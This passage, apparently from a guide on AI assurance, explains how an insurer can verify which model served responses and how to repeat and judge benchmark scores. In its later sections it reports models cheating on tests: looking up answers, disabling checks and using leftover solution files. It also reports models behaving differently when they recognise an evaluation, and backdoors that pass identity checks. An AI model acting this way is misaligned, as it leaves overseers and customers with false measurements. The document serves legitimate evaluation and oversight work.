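Solberg's system, Sable, covers the whole reply, including random sampling from a fixed seed and the rule for when to stop. It handles up to 16,384 tokens, and on one graphics chip it proved a 4,096-token sequence through a model with 32 billion parameters in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents. It also proves a whole-number version of the model, whose top choice matched the original's at 86.3% of positions. The bigger limitation is that each proof reveals a little about the computation. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. A developer that proved 59 responses a day would reach that in eleven months, so for now Sable suits models whose weights are already public.

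Song's FlashProve-Next handles the rounding problem by leaving the service's floating-point arithmetic alone and checking a random sample of the operations, allowing each a small rounding error. The commitment covers hidden instructions as well as weights. In tests on five models, it checked roughly 3.8 million pieces of honest computation and wrongly rejected none. However, the default settings, which Song chose to catch wholesale swaps, let a provider replace just under half of the generated tokens and still pass. Lowering that limit from 50% to 10% makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation. The system has produced proofs for a model with 0.6 billion parameters in 450 seconds, but Song has only partly tested it on larger models.

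### How many responses to check

Checking a random sample of responses can reveal a substituted model without proof for every response. Suppose 5% of the help line's responses come from another model, and the insurer checks *n* random responses with a test that makes no errors. The chance that the sample contains no substituted response is 0.95ⁿ. This is 4.85% for 59 responses, the smallest sample that detects the substitution with at least 95% probability. If the share is 1%, the insurer needs 299 checks. If it is 1 in 1,000, the insurer needs 2,995, the same number as in the poison test, which uses the same arithmetic.

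The sample size hardly depends on how many responses the help line gives. If it gives 100,000 a day and each proof takes 72 times as much computing as an ordinary request, 59 proofs a day add about 4% to the computing the provider uses to read requests. Proving every response would multiply that computing by more than 70.

The insurer should draw the sample from its own records after its customers have received the responses. If the provider knew in advance which responses the insurer would check, it could use the right model only for those. A missing proof should count as a failure. Otherwise, the provider could blame a crashed server whenever the insurer picked a response from a substitute model.

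When the provider's own software chooses what to check, the provider can also discard an unfavorable choice and try again. Song's design assumes up to 2⁶⁴ attempts. If half of the computation is bad, 105 samples would all miss it with probability 0.5¹⁰⁵, so the provider's chance of success across all those attempts is at most 2⁶⁴ × 0.5¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻⁴¹, or about 1 in 2 trillion. An insurer that draws its own sample doesn't need to allow for retries.

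A random sample tests the overall share of substituted responses, so it can miss a substitution that affects few customers. If the provider uses the cheaper model for only one language, and 1% of customers write in that language, 59 checks have a 45% chance of catching the substitution. As in the poison test, assurance for each language requires a full sample in that language.

The figure of 59 also depends on the checks never erring. If a check catches only 80% of substituted responses, the insurer needs 74 checks. A one-token proof could catch far fewer. If the cheaper model's first token matches release 4.2's top choice for 80% of requests, only a fifth of the substituted responses would fail, and the insurer would need 299 checks.

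False alarms are a worse problem for a rule that allows no failures. If an honest provider serves the ordinary floating-point model and the whole-number version disagrees 6.8% of the time, about four of 59 one-token checks will fail, and the chance that none fails is 1.6%. The insurer would have to allow some failures and then need a larger sample to distinguish substitution from rounding.

### When the right model gives the wrong answer

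A proof that a particular model produced an output can be valid even when the output is wrong. If release 4.2 tells a help-line customer that her policy covers an operation it excludes, a proof that release 4.2 produced that answer is still valid. Likewise, a model with a hidden backdoor passes every identity check, because the backdoor is in the committed weights.

If the insurer confirms that the model used in June is the one tested in March, it can apply the March refusal rate to the June responses, provided that the filters, settings and hidden instructions are also the same. The rate still applies only to requests about poison, because the original test covered no others.

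Anthropic suggests such proofs could help regulators enforce a rule that a company's chips may only serve existing models, not train stronger ones. But 孙 points out that the proofs would show that the declared work took place, and could not rule out that the company was training another model at the same time.

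## Repeating reported test results and judging what they show

Once the insurer knows that its customers are reaching release 4.2, it can assess the developer's published scores for that release. Suppose the developer advertises that release 4.2 answered 80% of a 200-question insurance test correctly. An assessor who repeats the test and gets about 80% has verified the score. Validating the score means deciding whether a model that achieves it will give the help line's customers correct answers. Repeating the test can't settle this, because a faulty answer key will mark the same good answers wrong every time.

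### What a repeat has to hold fixed

The research group Epoch AI publishes unusually thorough instructions for FrontierMath, its test of very hard math problems. The settings in the table come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| What to fix | FrontierMath's setting | How a change could move the score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The dated release and its reasoning setting | A newer checkpoint or less reasoning gives different answers |
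| Questions | Version 2, with 338 problems, all but 12 of them private | Version 1 contained many errors |
| Prompt | Published in full | Clearer instructions prevent misunderstandings |
| Tools | Python with eight named libraries, 30 seconds per call | A model without Python has to calculate by hand |
| Attempts | One submitted answer per run | Extra attempts add chances to succeed |
| Time and computing | At most 1,000,000 tokens, with a forced answer after 660,000 | A model that needs longer gets no credit |
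| Scoring program | Runs the submitted answer for up to 30 seconds | A stricter program rejects answers in an unexpected format |

Government AI institutes from nine countries and the European Union completed joint guidance on automated tests in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In the guidance, *Best Practice*, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks testers to record further details, including which company served the model, whether its safety filters were on, and which version of the test code they ran. It also asks them to keep every question, answer and mark. An assessor who gets a different average can use those logs to find the questions on which the two runs differ.

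Tests with the same name can contain different questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describes Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, uses only the 2,158 that don't include images. Its *AI Model Evaluations* also lists HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000. A developer that reports an HLE score should say which set it used.

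Another AI model often marks the answers, and the institutes recommend checking its marks against human marks on a representative sample. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that scores had risen slightly because it had improved its grading.

The rule for counting attempts can matter even more. A model with an 80% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent try will get at least one of four tries right 99.8% of the time, but all four right only 41% of the time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on easy questions arranged in groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of single questions correctly, but they got all four variants right in only 85.8% of groups on average. For the insurer, a score that counts the best of four tries is nearly useless, because a customer gets one answer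 and can't tell whether it is correct.

### What published reports leave out

Most published scores lack the details needed to repeat them. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 tests. They looked for two basic settings, the temperature and the maximum length of a response, plus a few more for tests of agents. At least one of these was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and scoring rule. No agent result included the test plan or the limits on the run.

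Developers gave less detail than outsiders did. In the 180 cases where both had reported a score for the same model and test, outsiders had filled in an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, and developers had filled in none.

Some of the missing settings may appear in documents that the collection didn't include. But the standard was low, since a report on an ordinary test could meet it without giving the prompt. The missing details make a failed repeat hard to interpret. If the insurer's assessor gets 71% instead of 80%, it can't tell whether the developer exaggerated or used a better prompt.

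Readers rarely have a second result to compare with the first. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-test pairs had scores reported by only one party.

### How much of a score could be luck

Even a perfectly documented test samples only some of the questions that customers might ask. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* questions, the standard error is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.8 × 0.2/200) ≈ 0.028

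For a score of 80% on 200 questions, the 95% interval for the true rate is about 74.5% to 85.5%, which is 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.5 percentage points, either way. This assumes the questions are a random sample of the kind that matters.

| Questions | 95% interval around a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 50 | ± 11.1 points |
| 200 | ± 5.5 points |
| 1,000 | ± 2.5 points |
| 2,500 | ± 1.6 points |

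An advertised improvement from 78% to 80% on 200 questions could easily be luck. If two models each answer their own random set of 200 questions, their scores have to differ by about 8 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

Smaller gaps can be convincing when both models answer the same questions. Suppose a rival model gets 168 of 200 questions right (84%) and release 4.2 gets 160 (80%). If the rival alone was right on 20 questions and release 4.2 alone on 12, two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven about 22% of the time. If the rival alone was right on nine and release 4.2 alone on one, the probability is only about 2%. Both cases produce the same total scores, so the assessor needs the results for each question to know how convincing the gap is.

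An older FrontierMath result shows how little one can conclude from a short test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 research-level problems, one more than Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a lead Epoch AI called statistically insignificant. A score of six out of 48 is compatible with a true success rate of about 6% to 25%. GPT-5 Pro also solved six problems in a second run, but only four were the same as in the first.

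Some leaderboards show this uncertainty. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025) includes a margin of error for each score, and seven models with scores between 6.58% and 8.61% shared fourth place.

When an assessor repeats a test on the same questions, the only chance variation in the score comes from the model's own randomness. If release 4.2 had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, the scores from two runs would differ by more than five points about one time in five. If it always got the same 160 questions right, the scores would be identical. Reuel and colleagues found differences above 5% in 94 of the 181 cases where they could compare scores from several organizations. They used the same threshold for every test regardless of its length, so some of those differences may be due to chance.

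The assessor and the developer should agree before the repeat on how far the two results may differ. Running each of 200 questions ten times reduces the effect of the model's randomness on the score, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 200 questions.

### Faults in the questions

The insurance test could measure the wrong thing even if every score on it is accurate. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions about insurance law may still misunderstand a customer who describes an operation vaguely and leaves out the date. In their guidance, the institutes advise testers to define in advance the ability they want to measure, explain how the questions relate to it, and imitate the conditions of real use where practical. They also warn that testers who use automated grading are tempted to measure whatever a machine can easily mark. For the help line, real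 customer questions with the names removed would make a better test than an exam.

The answer key can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels across ten widely used test sets are wrong. If 10% of a test's answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores about 90%, and a model that scores higher has probably given some of the same wrong answers as the key.

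Errors in test questions and answers are a worse problem on very hard tests, where few people can check them. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Outside experts judged each question and answer, several AI models tried to solve it eight times, and in-house experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689, more than a quarter of the test.

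One faulty question concerned a technique in which a large model accepts or rejects words proposed by a small one. It asked what share of words would be accepted if the two models were identical. In theory the answer is exactly 1, but the official answer was "less than 1" because of rounding differences in the hardware, so a model that gave the textbook answer was marked wrong.

The corrections raised the scores of the seven models in the study's main table by about 8 to 12 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, rose from 40.4% to 48.2%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 24.9% to 36.4%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, the gains were 30 to 40 points. Comparing these gains with the overall ones suggests that about a quarter of the questions had needed such a change. Some of the 1,143 corrections changed only the explanation, which graders don't use. The models' ranking hardly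 changed, so the errors had distorted estimates of each model's knowledge more than comparisons between models.

These corrected scores need checking too. The study's text and table disagree about some of the gains by up to about one point. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested, although the Qwen model in the table gained less than most. They also looked for suspicious questions by checking where the models disagreed with the official answers. This works well for errors that lower scores, but it misses questions where the official answer is wrong and the models make the same mistake.

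FrontierMath had a similar problem even though expert mathematicians wrote and vetted it. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in June and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores from before June are therefore not directly comparable with later ones.

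The insurer's assessor could ask claims specialists to check a random sample of the marked answers, including some that the test counted as correct. If they checked only the 40 questions that release 4.2 got wrong, corrections could only raise its score.

### Developers who have seen the test

A developer that has the questions in advance can train a model on them, and contamination tests may not detect this. The developer can also use the test to choose between versions of a model without training on the questions.

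OpenAI announced its o3 model on December 20, 2024, and reported that the model had solved 25.2% of the math benchmark FrontierMath, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The public did not know until that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems and could see their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would receive only the problems.

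Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this. In the comments on the critical post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI apologized and said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. OpenAI said that it had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. Epoch AI's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had tested the model on problems OpenAI hadn't seen.

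Several people in the discussion objected that a promise not to train on the problems was too narrow. A developer could still test dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raised the score. An outsider would find this hard to detect, and the final score would overstate the model's performance on new problems.

The later results for GPT-5 Pro give some evidence on whether access helped. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 research-level problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI had withheld the other 20. Over its two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved three of the 28 (11%) and five of the 20 withheld problems (25%). If access had given the model a large advantage, we would expect it to have solved a larger share of the problems OpenAI had. But eight solved problems are too few to rule out a small advantage, and the withheld problems may have been easier.

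Reporting scores separately for seen and unseen questions is good practice for any test that a developer has helped fund. Artificial Analysis (2026) went further in September by giving more weight in its overall index to tests with private questions. The insurer can get the same protection by having its assessor write new questions and keep them private until the test.

### Choosing which score to publish

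A developer can inflate its score without seeing the questions in advance if it can take a test many times in private and publish only the best result. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) analyzed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that the Arena had let a few providers test many variants privately and release only the best. One provider, which the first version of the study named as Meta, had tested 27 variants.

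Luck alone can have a large effect. Suppose 27 variants all have a true success rate of 80%, and each answers its own random 200 questions. The best of them will score between 85% and 86% on average, though it is no better than the others.

The Arena disputed parts of the study. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* stated that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, and that the study's figure was 8.8% because it left out models such as Llama and Gemma. LMArena also objected to the claim that private testing could raise a score by more than 100 points, because the numbers behind it did not come from the Arena. The Decoder reports that the Arena denied that submitting several variants automatically gives a provider an advantage, and said it tries to meet all providers' testing requests. Researchers at Cohere, a competitor of the providers the study criticized,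 took part in the study.

The Arena's main defense was that it publishes only the score of the model a provider releases, so the provider can't report its highest private result. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a provider can still test dozens of variants and release the one that scored highest.

Willison seems right about the incentive, but the size of the bias depends on which votes the Arena counts. If it ranked a released model only on votes cast after the provider had chosen it, a variant that had scored well by luck would fall back to its true level. The provider would still have picked the variant that Arena users liked best, perhaps because it was friendlier or wrote longer answers, and an insurance customer may want different things.

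An assessor can ask the developer to list every version it tested and every score it got. Agreeing in advance on which run will count is better, but rare. Reuel and colleagues recorded no pre-registered plan for any of the 635 tests in their collection.

### Weak prompting can hide an ability

All of these problems concern scores that may be too high, but when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the risk is that its score is too low.

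Suppose an assessor turns off release 4.2's filters and asks it fifty technical questions about making poisons. It answers 20% correctly with a bare prompt, and 60% with clearer instructions, a calculator and more time to reason. Both scores are accurate. A developer that wants its model to appear safe has a reason to publish the lower one, but a determined poisoner would probably use something closer to the second setup.

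The institutes use the term "capability elicitation" for the search for better settings. They recommend dividing the questions into three groups before starting. The tester experiments freely on two to five questions, uses 70–80% of the questions to improve the prompt and settings, and keeps the remaining 20–30% for the final score. If the tester used the same questions to improve the prompt and to calculate the score, they might pick a prompt that happens to suit those questions, and the score would be too high.

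This protection makes the final score less precise. If the tester keeps 50 of 200 questions for the final score, the margin of error around a score of 80% doubles from 5.5 to 11.1 points. According to the guidance, the shares are only a rule of thumb, and a very large test doesn't need to use most of its questions for tuning. For a short test, the assessor may do better to write more questions.

Even careful elicitation can't prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a better prompt or spend more on computing. The assessor can report that the model scored 60% after two weeks of trying to improve the prompt on a stated budget. The developer should not present that score as the most the model could ever achieve.

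A high score is usually better evidence that the model has an ability, if the model didn't cheat. Models sometimes search for the answers online, disable a check they would fail, or find a solution file someone left on the test machine. The institutes recommend cutting off internet access unless the task needs it, isolating the machine, and scanning the records for signs of cheating. Epoch AI allowed web searches in its GPT-5 Pro test because the problems were private, so the model could look up mathematics but not the answers.

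### Models that recognize a test

A model may also behave differently when the prompt suggests it is being tested. In the Transluce experiment, models became slightly more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. If release 4.2 does the same, its refusal rate in the assessor's test will be higher than the rate customers see.

Assessors can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting these remarks with the test results and discussing how they might have affected the results. It cautions that a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this is an open research problem. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that the model mistook the test for real use.

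Counting the runs in which a model mentions being tested doesn't show whether recognizing the test changed its behavior. Suppose the model mentions a test in 100 of 1,000 runs and gives no harmful answers in those, but gives nine in the other 900. The harmful-answer rates are 0% and 1%, but if the true rate were 1% in both groups, 100 runs would still contain no harmful answers about 37% of the time.

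An experiment like Transluce's would give clearer evidence. Suppose release 4.2 gives harmful answers to 1% of several thousand ordinary customer messages, but to only 0.2% of the same messages when they mention a safety evaluation. Mentioning the evaluation has then changed the model's behavior, and the insurer should rely on the 1% figure. If the rates are the same, the assessor has ruled out a large effect only for that cue. The model may still behave differently when it sees other cues, such as unusually tidy requests or obviously invented customer details.
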